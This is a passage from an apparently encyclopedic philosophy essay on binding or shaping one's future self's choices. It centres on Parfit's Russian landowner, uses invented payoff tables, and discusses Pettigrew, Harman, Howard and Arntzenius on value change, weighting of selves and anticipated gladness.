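# Shaping How One's Future Selves and Successors Will Choose

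## Why an agent might worry about how it will choose later

People's values change over a lifetime, and sometimes a person can see the change coming. A radical may expect to grow conservative, and a recruit to a profession may know that its members nearly always end up thinking alike. Such a person can leave later decisions to her future self, or she can act now to shape or restrict them. Philosophers and economists have studied this choice from several angles, including prudence, self-control and personal identity.

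Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse. His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document. Parfit uses the case to ask whether the man can release her from her promise, but it also raises the earlier question of whether he had good reason to sign at all.

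Some numbers make his choice easier to follow. They are invented for illustration.

| What happens to the land | Worth to him by his present values | Worth to him if his values change |
|---|---|---|
| He gives it away | 100 | 20 |
| He keeps it | 0 | 100 |

He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that his values will change, whether or not he signs. Signing makes him worse off by 5 whether or not they change, because of lawyers' fees, say, and a quarrel with his father. Once he has signed the document, it is binding.

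By his present values, he should sign. If he does, the peasants get the land for certain, which is worth 100 minus the cost of 5, or 95. If he does not, they get it only if his ideals survive, and a 40 percent chance of 100 is worth 40. With these payoffs, signing is better whenever the chance of change is above 5 percent. By the values he may come to hold, signing is much worse, because he gets 20, minus the cost, when he could have had 100. The young man still has to decide which column to use, and theories differ on whose values count. He also cannot simply add the columns together, since 100 on one scale need not equal 100 on the other.

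### Terms

An agent's *choice procedure* is whatever it uses to turn a situation into a choice. It consists of the agent's values and a *decision rule*, the method for picking an option given those values and the agent's beliefs. Maximizing expected value, as in the calculation above, is one decision rule. A *successor* is whoever will choose after the present agent and under its influence. The young Russian's successor is himself in middle age, but a successor can also be a descendant, a later member of an institution, or the program that results when a program rewrites itself.

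An agent judges from the *present standpoint* when it judges outcomes by the values it holds at the time of decision, as in the first column. Those values can concern the distant future, as the young man's do when he considers what happens to the land decades from now. An agent judges from the *later standpoint* when it judges outcomes by the values its successor will hold when those outcomes arrive, as in the second column.

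A *value change* is any lasting change in what an agent values, whether good or bad. *Corruption* is a value change for the worse, but the standard for "worse" is part of the dispute. If it means only "worse by the values I hold now," then losing any ideal a person still holds automatically counts as corruption, and the word adds only emotional force to the young man's case. If it means more than that, someone has to explain what the further standard is.

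The history of the example shows how easily the verdict can become part of the description. In the book, the young man tells his wife to regard the husband who comes asking as his "corrupted later self." In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where Parfit first published the case, the young man calls that husband only his "later self." The facts are otherwise the same. "Corrupted" is the young man's own judgment, and a reader can accept the rest of the story without accepting it.

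### Three things he might fear

The most obvious worry is that the agent will come to want different things. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) sorts such changes by speed, duration and cause. Some happen gradually and for no particular reason, like the "dreary safari" from the political left to the right that the playwright Alan Bennett saw some people make as they aged. Others follow a shock, such as being diagnosed with a serious illness. Others result from the agent's own decision. For example, someone who prizes self-direction might join the police, knowing that officers there nearly always take on their colleagues' values. Someone happy with friends and volunteer work might adopt a child, expecting to care more about the child than about either.

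The Russian's change is gradual and lasting, and Parfit gives no cause for it. Owning the estates might itself cause the change. In that case, inheriting the land would resemble joining the police, and giving it up early might also preserve his ideals. In the table, the chance of change is 60 percent either way, which excludes this possibility.

He might instead fear that he will come to use a different decision rule. Suppose he still cares about the peasants exactly as he does now, but comes to judge every option by its worst possible result. Giving them land could end in a failed harvest and ruinous debt, so he keeps the land.

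An example of Pettigrew's, about something much smaller, shows how far the rule alone can alter the outcome. At one o'clock a worker would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to spend none, and would least like to spend thirty. She knows that once she has logged on she will want the thirty, and that half an hour later she will be back to her original ranking. Three people with exactly these preferences can end up in three different places:

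- One does whatever she most prefers at each moment. She logs on for five minutes and stays for thirty.
- Another practices *sophisticated choice*: she chooses now in the light of an accurate forecast of how she will in fact choose later. She foresees the thirty minutes and never logs on.
- The last practices *resolute choice*: she adopts a plan and keeps to it later, although her preferences at that time favor departing from it. She logs on and leaves after five minutes.

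Anyone who wants to predict a successor therefore needs to know its decision rule as well as its values.

The remaining fear is weakness of will, which means doing one thing while judging that another would be better. If this is the Russian's trouble, the second column of the table is wrong, because at fifty he still rates giving the land away at 100. He intends to do it but keeps putting it off because the house is comfortable and the paperwork is dull. The document would then help him do what he still thinks is right, so he would have little reason to complain about it.

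Temptation is similar to weakness. Pettigrew's worker really does prefer the thirty minutes while she is logged on, so her preferences could be said to have changed. Pettigrew also reports another description, in which her true preferences stay the same and a baser urge temporarily overrides them. Neither description makes it a value change in the sense used here, because the shift does not last. Pettigrew suggests that people may side so readily with the earlier self in such cases partly because the preference comes and goes with the situation. By half past one, the worker again agrees with what she thought at one o'clock.

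Parfit distinguishes his Russian landowner from people whose judgment is clouded. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, the friend may think herself still bound when he does beg, because addiction clouds judgment. Extreme pain or stress can have the same effect, as can extraordinary temptation, such as Odysseus felt when he heard the Sirens. But Parfit asks us to suppose that the landowner's wife sees no failure of judgment in her husband, only the loss of his ideals. Odysseus can thank his crew for tying him up once the ship has passed the island, whereas the landowner, if his new values last, will never thank anyone for the document. The young man therefore cannot defend it by saying that he will be grateful in the end.

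Some real cases are harder to classify. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether people who must choose on behalf of someone in the later stages of dementia should be guided by the values that person used to hold or by the person's current perspective. Dementia can take away both old concerns and the ability to think about them, and it may be hard to say which loss explains a given wish. The Russian case is useful because that ability stays intact.

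### Who is harmed if he does nothing?

Suppose the young man never signs and his values change. He inherits the estates, enjoys them and is glad he kept them. He no longer has the outlook that would have made him disappointed, so it is unclear whether he has harmed anyone by not signing.

The peasants are the most obvious people he might have wronged, since they go without the land. But whether he has wronged them or merely not given them a gift depends on whether they had a claim to the land, and a socialist and a landowner disagree about that. Other cases have no one in the peasants' position. Parfit quotes one from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If his values change in this way, no one else need lose anything, and the older man will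 be pleased with the result. Yet many people in the young man's place would feel that they had something to resist.

Signing the document, however, gives the man's later self a grievance. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) objects that the young man signs away an inheritance that belongs to his later self. If we simply count the man's own complaints, both when he is young and later in life, only signing looks objectionable.

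The young man can answer that his values are about the world, not his later satisfaction. He can draw on Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. As an example of the second kind, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing of her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon end. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed, even after his death, when he will want nothing.

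The young Russian's wish is like the wish about Venice. He wants the peasants to have the land, whether or not he will later care. He has already taken the landowner's contentment into account and still puts the value of keeping the land at 0, so telling him that he will be glad gives him no new information. He can also coherently think, "The peasants ought to have this land, and one day I may stop believing so." Parfit points out that, although nobody can honestly say that something is true and that he does not now believe it, anyone can say that it is true and that he may stop believing it.

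This explains why the young man cares, but it does not show that the older man should go along. In a variation on the Venice case, Parfit imagines that he works and pays for fifty years to save the city, then stops caring because his taste in architecture changes. Most people would find it hard to believe that he must keep paying because the desire was strong, long-lived and unconditional. Parfit thinks it plausible that someone who has lost a desire by changing his mind about what is worth wanting can rationally ignore it, unless he regards the change as a corruption. The landowner does not regard his own change that way. So an unconditional desire can still apply to the time after its owner loses it, yet give the later man no reason that he can recognize.

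The other answer sides with the landowner, on the grounds that the older man will know better. By fifty he will have run an estate, dealt with the peasants as people and perhaps seen what became of land that other heirs gave away. If age brings knowledge, the young man should give his future judgments more weight than his present ones. Parfit accepts this conditional and infers that someone who believes he is always growing wiser, and who can predict a particular change of mind, has in effect changed his mind already. The young man cannot comfortably say both that his older self will be right about the land and that he is right about it now. If he puts the chance of changing his mind at only 60 percent, he need not give up his socialism, but assuming that age brings knowledge, he would have to hold it less firmly than his visit to the lawyer suggests.

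The assumption that people grow wiser with age is open to doubt, though. Ideals fade for many reasons, and judgment often declines. Parfit's evidence is that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. He finds growing wiser no more likely, in general, than growing less wise. That seems right, so being older does not by itself show which self has the better judgment about the land.

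The two answers conflict less than they seem to. A man whose values are about the world has reason to want to be right about it, and so to listen to a successor who has learned something. But the 60 percent covers changes of heart with very different causes. He might see gifts of land fail and conclude that he was mistaken, or he might simply get used to good dinners. He would like to guard against the second kind of change while still allowing the first, but the document he has signed, with his wife pledged to refuse him, guards against both.

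## Whose values should judge the outcome

The young Russian's table has one column for the values he holds now and one for the values he may come to hold. The simplest argument for using his present values is that he has to decide now and has no other values to decide with. This is roughly what Parfit calls the *present-aim theory*. In its instrumental version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfill his present desires. A deliberative version replaces these with the desires he would have now if he knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit defends a critical version, in which some desires give no good reason for acting even if they survive clear thinking. His example is a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a milder pain on Wednesday.

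Despite its name, the present-aim theory can take account of the distant future. Suppose someone in pain can press a button that stops the pain for a few minutes but then brings it back for fifty years. A person who cared only about his present state of mind would press it. The present-aim theory does not necessarily imply that he should, since he may now want very badly to avoid those fifty years. The Russian's wish about the land also concerns what happens decades later, so if he would still be a socialist after reflection and his socialism is not irrational in itself, he should sign under all three versions of the theory.

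Parfit's main target is the self-interest theory, on which each person should make his own life go as well as possible and count every part of it equally. Under this theory, a person may favor himself over other people but may not favor the moment at which he is acting. Parfit thinks this combination cannot be defended. Anyone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person, so if reasons can depend on who is asking, they can also depend on when. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already noticed that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, someone may equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Sidgwick's own principle of rational benevolence avoids this problem because it is neutral between people as well as between times.

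One problem with relying on present desires is that people sometimes do not care about their own futures. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. He could end up in a wheelchair for life, and he sincerely does not care. If only present desires count, he seems to have no reason to be careful, which is hard to accept. A defender of the critical version can reply that reason requires everyone to care about all parts of their own future, though not necessarily above everything else. The mountaineer then has a reason to use a rope, and the Russian can still care more about the peasants than about his later comfort. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that some facts about a later self count whether or not the present self cares about them, and still has to say which facts those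 are.

### Giving every time of life equal weight

*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the timing of a benefit, harm or desire does not in itself affect how much it should count. The best argument for it is that a later pain will be no less painful when it comes. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit calls this argument excellent but adds that a self-interest theorist cannot use it, because a pain is also no less painful when someone else feels it.

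Most people care whether pain is in the past or the future. Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation without anesthetic yesterday or is about to have a one-hour operation today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation, and he thinks most people would feel the same. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that this preference is a mistake. He thinks favoring the future over the past leads to imprudent planning, just as favoring the near future does, and that reason requires complete neutrality about time.

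That dispute does not settle what the Russian should do, because his two selves disagree about more than pleasure and pain. Greene asks how people can best pursue fixed goals, but the Russian has two sets of goals. Neutrality can help the landowner only if it extends to aims. David Sobel, a philosopher whose view Shemmer discusses, offers a principle of this kind: if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it later. This gives the right answer for the mountaineer, who will have strong reason to avoid pain.

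Shemmer imagines that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He does not think such a life is illegitimate, but it does not attract him, and he doubts that he must start working now for its success. The rich man will be the same person as him, but he thinks this no more obliges him to start now than the fact that a birthday ten years away will be his gives him a reason to celebrate it today. He concludes that the reasons a person will have in the future only sometimes bear on present decisions.

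### Tastes and ideals

Parfit's distinction between ordinary desires and desires that rest on ideals or value judgments helps explain when they do. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example of an ordinary desire. On Monday, a friend offers to bring Pettigrew ice cream on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays but dark chocolate on Fridays. Clearly he should ask for the chocolate, and he can do so without deciding that anything is wrong with his Monday taste for lemon.

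Someone whose desire rests on an ideal also believes that its object is worth wanting. Nagel sees two ways for his risk-loving young man to respond to the prospect of turning respectable. The young man can treat both sets of values as preferences about how to live, and so take care to keep a respectable life possible. Or he can give his later values no weight because he is convinced they are worthless.

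Parfit points out that if a young man had to give equal weight to all his present and future desires, he would have to treat his ideals as preferences. He could not sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self unless an impartial calculation favored signing. He could discount his later values because he might never come to hold them, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational, since the young man would be giving the same weight to what he believes is justified and what he believes is worthless.

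The Russian's choice should therefore depend on whether he sees the change he expects as one of taste or of moral belief. If he is a socialist mainly because he enjoys the company of radicals, he is like the man ordering ice cream, and he should provide for a later taste for country life. If he believes that the peasants ought to have the land, he has no more reason to defer to his later opinion than to a mistake in arithmetic he expects to make.

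Some changes fit neither description. The young Parfit most wanted to be a poet, but he lost this desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. The Russian might likewise stop caring about the peasants while still agreeing that they should have the land. His older self would then have other interests but no opposing ideal. The two selves may also classify the same change differently, since the young man foresees losing an ideal that the landowner may later regard as a youthful enthusiasm.

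Parfit takes seriously the worry that it is presumptuous to assume that one's present values are the best justified. But this worry is not a reason to favor the landowner's values in particular. If the young man should give weight to values he rejects, on the grounds that the people who hold them may be right, he should give weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, not just those of the landowner he will become.

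### Looking for something that stays the same

Perhaps the Russian's values will not really change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker assumed that tastes are stable and tried to explain even addiction and the power of advertising that way, though people usually attribute both to changing tastes. Pettigrew finds this convincing for ice cream. All week, the man who orders it values the pleasure of eating, and only what gives him that pleasure changes. A joke by Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, depends on the same point. He once asked why he would want to like broccoli, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

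It is harder to say what stays the same for the Russian. Pettigrew thinks the most natural suggestion is that people always value getting what they endorse at the time. We would then judge each moment of a life by the values of the self who lives it, and add up the results. On this view the Russian should not sign, because the document would frustrate him as a landowner if his values change and would have only drawbacks if they do not.

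Pettigrew has two objections to the theory. The first involves a writer who knows that she will care intensely about having written a novel until the day she finishes it, and will then stop caring. She will never have a finished novel while she wants one, so under the theory she should not start, yet starting hardly seems irrational. The second is that the theory makes it too easy to give up one's values, because it gives no weight to a person's attachment to her present ones. Someone choosing between the police and a job in conservation would have to join the police if that job would suit her later, more conformist values even slightly better than conservation suits her present values.

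Another approach accepts that preferences change and appeals to *higher-order preferences*, preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew attributes something close to this view to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. It works well for one of his characters, who cares only about serious things but wishes he cared about them slightly less. He knows that spending time with a less serious friend would change him, so he has a reason to see more of her. The Russian in Parfit's story also has a clear higher-order preference. He tells his wife that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist.

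But higher-order preferences often change along with the others. At fifty, the Russian may well be glad that he has outgrown his socialism. To choose between his earlier and later higher-order preferences, he would need an even higher-order preference, which might change too. Pettigrew also asks why the higher-order preference should take priority. A man who wants to keep the estate but wishes he didn't want to could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish.

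### Averaging across selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves who have different values and take turns making decisions. The self whose turn it is should use a weighted average of the *utilities* that past, present and future selves assign to each outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much a self values an outcome, like the entries in the Russian's table. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child, for example, would average how much he now values adopting, how much his earlier selves valued it, and how much he would value it as a parent.

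He gives a broadly moral argument for this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Open for Debate blog with the same title as his book. The present self's decisions affect future selves, so it must take their values into account. It also owes something to any past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. It may be allowed to give its own values somewhat more weight, but these duties do not determine exactly how much weight each self's values should get.

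The Russian's case shows how much can depend on the weights. Let *w* be the weight he gives to his present values and 1 − *w* the weight he gives to the values he will have if he changes, leaving aside any earlier selves. Assume that a point is worth the same on both scales. As before, he has a 60 percent chance of changing, and signing loses 5 points.

| Judged by | If he signs | If he does not sign | Advantage of signing |
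|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | 100 − 5 = 95 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 | 55 |
| Later values | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68 | −53 |

The weighted advantage of signing is 55*w* − 53(1 − *w*), or 108*w* − 53. This is zero when *w* is 53/108, or about 0.49. If he gives his present values more weight than that, he should sign. With equal weights, the advantage of signing is one point.

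If the young man stays a socialist, the landowner never exists, so it may seem odd to consult the landowner's values about that case. In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what is prudent for her. Leaving out such attitudes makes no difference in the Russian's case. If he stays a socialist, the peasants get the land whether or not he signs, so only the cost of 5 is at stake, and it counts the same on both scales.

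The break-even weight doesn't vary much with his chance of changing, provided that chance is substantial. It would be 0.47 if he were certain to change and 0.54 if the chance were 30 percent.

The assumption about the two scales matters more. One method of comparison that Pettigrew considers, the zero-one rule, rescales each self's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. The young man's outcomes run from 0 to 100, but the landowner's run only from 15 to 100, so rescaling makes each of the landowner's points count for slightly more. The break-even weight rises to 0.53, and someone who weights the two selves equally should no longer sign, even though neither self's preferences have changed.

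The distinction between tastes and ideals can make a bigger difference. The landowner values keeping the land 80 points more than giving it away. Suppose 30 of those points come from a taste for comfort and 50 from a conviction that great estates should stay in the family. If the young man counts the taste but ignores the conviction because he now rejects it, signing is only 23 points worse by the landowner's values, instead of 53, and the break-even weight falls to about 0.29.

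This assumes that the young man can fill in the landowner's column. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, both change what a person cares about and teach her something she could not have learned without them. If Paul is right, a childless person cannot work out how much she would value life with her child, so she has no number to put into the average.

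One reply is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty and rely on what other parents report. If the Russian thought the landowner equally likely to value the estate at 60 or at 140, he could use 100 and get the same result as before. Paul objects that someone cannot learn from other people's reports what her own life would be like from the inside, and that a choice based on them would not be authentically hers. She suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. That may help a prospective parent, but the Russian's curiosity about his future character has little bearing on whether the peasants should get the land. He has presumably known landowners all his life, but he has mainly seen how they behave, which is weak evidence of how many points the estate is worth to them.

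### A later self with vile values

Suppose the Russian expects to become a man who enjoys having his peasants flogged. The averaging view seems to require him to give that man's values some weight, because the decision affects that man too. Even a small weight may be too much. If he gives his present values a weight of 0.9 and his later values 0.1, and he rates the floggings at −100 while his later self rates them at 1,000, the average is +10, which favors the floggings. Capping both scales would prevent this particular result, but the later self's cruelty would still count in favor of the floggings and could decide the outcome when other considerations were close.

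The argument from duty does not seem to require the young man to give weight to his later self's taste for cruelty. If he owes something to everyone his decision affects, he owes them concern for how their lives go, so he should not leave his later self destitute or in pain. But he would owe a cruel neighbor the same concern, and that would not oblige him to supply the neighbor with victims. He can therefore count his later self's interests without counting the taste for cruelty. An average of utilities does not allow this, because a utility measures everything that a self values about an outcome.

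Someone must then decide which values are vile, and only the young man can do so when the choice is made. If he may give zero weight to any later values he finds repugnant, averaging becomes the present-aim theory in the cases where his selves disagree most. As a socialist, he may find landlordism repugnant, and he may think the same of socialism once he is a landowner making his own choices.

The weights are also hard to settle when nobody's values are vile. Pettigrew describes a milder case than the Russian's, in which a man can irrevocably commit 10 percent of his pension payments to effective charities, knowing that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Both aims are decent, so excluding vile values will not decide between them.

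Agreeing to average also doesn't help if each self favors his own values. Suppose that the young Russian and the landowner each put 0.6 on their own values and 0.4 on the other's. By the young man's weights, signing beats not signing by 11.8 points, so he signs. Without the signature, the landowner would have kept the land, because by his weights keeping it scores 60 and giving it away scores 52. If both men weighted the two sets of values equally, giving the land away would win by 60 to 50, and the landowner would do it without any document. The young man has a reason to bind the landowner only because he expects him to use different weights or not to average at all.

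If there were a single correct set of values, both selves could defer to it and the problem would disappear. Pettigrew rejects this solution because it requires an objectivism about value that he considers extreme and implausible. But the young Russian may not need anything that strong to exclude the man who enjoys floggings. He needs a reason to call that change a corruption, and he must not be able to use the same reason just as easily against every later opinion he dislikes.

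## Does expecting to be glad afterward justify a choice?

The young Russian knows that if he keeps the land and his values change, he will be glad he kept it. This does not change what he wants for the peasants. But people often treat expected gladness as evidence about what they should do, and a friend might tell him that it is a reason to doubt his plan. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines when such evidence is any good. Harman gives the example of an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that if she worked on the paper, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work on it.

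"Glad" does not refer to a feeling here. It means preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise.

Harman's inference about the paper looks sound, but other inferences of the same form do not. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking about having a baby knows that it would make getting an education much harder, and that motherhood would be easier when she is older. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, but it doesn't follow that she should conceive now.

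In another case, someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She expects that the Reserves would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and that she would come to value these traits. Harman thinks this is also a bad argument for joining, though she admits the mistake is less obvious.

Her most controversial case concerns a deaf baby, Stevie, whose parents must decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so that its user can perceive speech. Deafness has shaped the characters of the parents' deaf friends, who value deaf culture. Neither these friends nor their parents wish a cure had been available. Stevie's parents infer that if they refuse the implant, they will love the man he becomes and be glad they refused. They conclude that they should refuse.

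Sometimes it is easy to see why expecting to be glad doesn't justify a choice. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so badly that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with them, but her gladness would be unreasonable. An explorer might know that she will come across misleading evidence and wrongly believe that her expedition was worth the expense, in which case her gladness would rest on a mistake. The teenage mother's gladness has neither defect, since she knows the facts and it is reasonable to love one's child.

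### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that this reasoning may rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should now prefer something to be true if she reasonably believes both that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Harman applies the principle to a teenager who has already decided to conceive and wants to justify her decision, because a teenager who is still undecided cannot yet predict that she will be glad she conceived.

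The principle resembles one about beliefs. If I reasonably expect to be 80 percent confident tomorrow that it will rain on Friday, and I will be at least as well placed to judge then as I am today, then I should arguably be 80 percent confident now. My future self is in effect an expert. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about Friday's rain will be the same tomorrow as it is today.

Harman denies that preferences always aim at whatever is best. If they did, the same argument would work for them. The mother can admit that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and that she would have loved a different child just as much, and still not wish that she had waited, because she loves the child she has. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she does not have this reason to prefer conceiving. Coming to love the child is enough to make her preference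 reasonable, even if she learns nothing and becomes no better a judge.

A critic might say that love has warped the mother's judgment, because a reasonable person prefers whatever she knows to be better. Harman considers a more careful version of this claim: a person should prefer an outcome if it is better in every way she ought to care about. This version does not count against the mother, since waiting would not have been better for her daughter, who would then never have existed. Stevie, however, would exist either way. If the implant would have been better for him, for his parents and overall, the claim implies that his parents should later wish they had chosen it. Harman thinks they can reasonably be glad they did not, because they love him as he has become.

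This part of Harman's argument depends on the claim that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing. She accepts the claim because she thinks what deaf culture offers does not outweigh what deafness takes away. Howard (2015) does not accept it, arguing in *Transforming Others* that the possibilities deafness opens up need not be worse than those it closes off, and that parents who refuse the implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason.

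Most of Harman's conclusions do not depend on the claim. To use Stevie's case against Reflection for Desires, she needs only to deny that his parents *should* prefer to refuse the implant, and the teenager's case, which does not involve deafness, also refutes the principle. She also does not need the claim to answer deaf adults who argue that because they are reasonably glad nobody cured them, nobody should cure deaf babies. Their gladness is reasonable because deafness has helped to make them who they are, but it has not yet shaped the babies.

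Harman's argument helps the young Russian. If Reflection for Desires were true, he could resist the landowner's opinion only by calling it unreasonable or by claiming that the landowner will be a worse judge. Without the principle, he can grant that the landowner will be sensible and reasonably attached to his house and the life he has led there. The young man does not yet have that attachment, so he need not share the preference that comes from it.

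Harman's counterexamples all involve love, however, and the philosopher Philip Pettit worried that the principle may fail only in such cases. She replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too quick, because the argument that a future self is an expert still applies when the only change is in how well someone judges. If the landowner had changed his mind because he had thought harder about property, his opinion should trouble the young man more than if he had grown fond of the house.

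### Being glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties, and she will be glad about that too. The same reasoning therefore implies that she should both conceive now and wait, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

One might try to repair the argument by concluding only that both choices are reasonable, since she will be glad either way. This removes the contradiction, but Harman thinks the reasoning is still bad, because the girl's life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable to conceive now, and she can see this herself.

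Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice does not help either. Harman describes a woman named Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has no more children, she will be mildly glad of it. If she has a fifth, she will be intensely glad she did, even if stopping at four was the right choice, because she will love it and find the thought of life without that child unbearable.

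Harman still thinks expected gladness is usually a good reason to believe that a choice is right. In the case of the paper, things will go better if she works, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her expected gladness would not be good evidence if it would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, or if it would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. This last exception may well apply to the landowner, who might be unable to imagine himself as an aging radical with no estate.

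Pettigrew goes further and calls such reasoning "always deeply mistaken," even when someone uses it to decide whether to go for a run or watch a movie. One of his objections is that it ignores what a person wants now. A reader choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel may know that she will get caught up in whichever she reads and be glad she chose it. If she strongly prefers the romance now and will be equally pleased with either book afterward, her current preference should decide which she reads.

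His other objection is that the reasoning compares the wrong things. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two set menus, each of which starts with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. Invented numbers make the point clearer:

| Menu | Value of lemon sorbet after the pill | Value of dark chocolate ice cream after the pill | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 90 | 100 | Lemon sorbet |
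| Pill B | −100 | −90 | Dark chocolate ice cream |

The diner will wish he were eating chocolate if he takes Pill A, and will be glad to be eating chocolate instead of sorbet if he takes Pill B. But he should obviously choose Pill A, because it will make him love his dessert. If he asks only whether he will be glad, he compares the two desserts using the tastes that one pill gives him. Pettigrew, who thinks a decision should average the values of present and later selves, says the diner should judge each dessert by the tastes he will have when he eats it, and then compare how much he will value each.

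That is convincing for desserts but less so for ideals, where a later self's enthusiasm can decide the outcome, as it did for the man who enjoys floggings. Pettigrew can reduce this problem by giving less weight to later selves whose values differ greatly from the present self's.

Howard instead proposes considering later attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. Suppose someone must choose between working on her paper and seeing an old friend. She will be glad whichever she does, although neither choice will transform her or give her a new attachment. Howard concludes that expecting to be glad about an option is never enough to justify choosing it. A person also needs reason to think she would regret the alternative, and both the gladness and the regret must be reasonable.

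This test supports working on the paper rather than going to the movie. It does not settle Stevie's case, since he would probably grow up to be glad of whichever choice his parents made. It also does not help Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Howard stresses that such a result does not show that the options are equally good. It means the decision has to rest on something else.

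The Russian is neither like Stevie nor like Milo. Using the numbers from his table, and assuming that he gives the land away himself if he remains a socialist, he has four possible futures:

| | His values change | He remains a socialist |
|---|---|---|
| He signs | Gets 15 and could have had 100 | Gets 95 and could have had 100 |
| He does not sign | Gets 100 and would have had 15 | Gets 100 and would have had 95 |

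In each of these futures, he prefers not to have signed. If his later attitudes are all reasonable, Howard's test clearly implies that he should not sign. Yet by his present values, signing is better by 55 points.

Fire insurance shows why this happens. Someone who buys insurance and never has a fire may wish she had saved the money, but if her house burns down she will be glad she bought it. The Russian's document insures him against losing his ideals, but if he loses them, he will no longer want the payout. He could reject the verdict by calling the landowner's regret unreasonable, but that is what he and the landowner disagree about. Harman considers a principle much like Howard's and leaves open whether it is true. The Russian's case is a reason to doubt it, at least when a person's values will change whatever he chooses.

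### A rule against foreseeable regret

Some philosophers have argued that foreseeing regret is itself a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes his maxim from an Edith Piaf song: a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He states one version as an equation, which he calls Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now, and the right-hand side is her present expectation of how desirable X will be to her later. The young Russian violates this rule because signing is better by 55 points for him now, but he expects it to be worse by 53 points for him later. Rescaling the later values cannot remove the conflict, since his later self will think signing was a mistake whichever values he ends up with.

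Arntzenius accepts that people's tastes can change. Someone may prefer bananas to oranges today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She breaks the rule only if she would now choose a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

He objects that such a pattern could cost her money. Suppose a stand delivers orange juice every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days, but tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch back. She ends up with the orange juice she would have had anyway and is 20 cents poorer. Arntzenius admits that she can refuse the first switch if she sees this coming, but he still finds something "deeply worrying" about her desires. It is harder to share that worry about the Russian, because his present wishes do not conflict with each other and he would get what he wants by making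 sure that the landowner cannot switch back.

Arntzenius relies only on a weaker rule, which forbids foreseeable conflicts that arise merely from learning new evidence. Suppose a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs learns something she isn't allowed to tell you, but she can tell you what to do. Surely you should follow her advice, and a better-informed future self who still shares your values deserves the same trust.

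The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that shows why the parallel with belief holds in such cases. Suppose I know that every piece of evidence I might receive by tomorrow would rationally lead me to value an option at 10. I must receive one of them, and the option is worth 10 to me given any of them, so it is worth 10 to me now. The argument doesn't apply if my rating will change for a reason other than new evidence. The landowner may have learned a good deal about farming, but he is less like the friend with the same values than like an adviser who knows more about farming and also wants to keep the land.

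### When the process produces the liking

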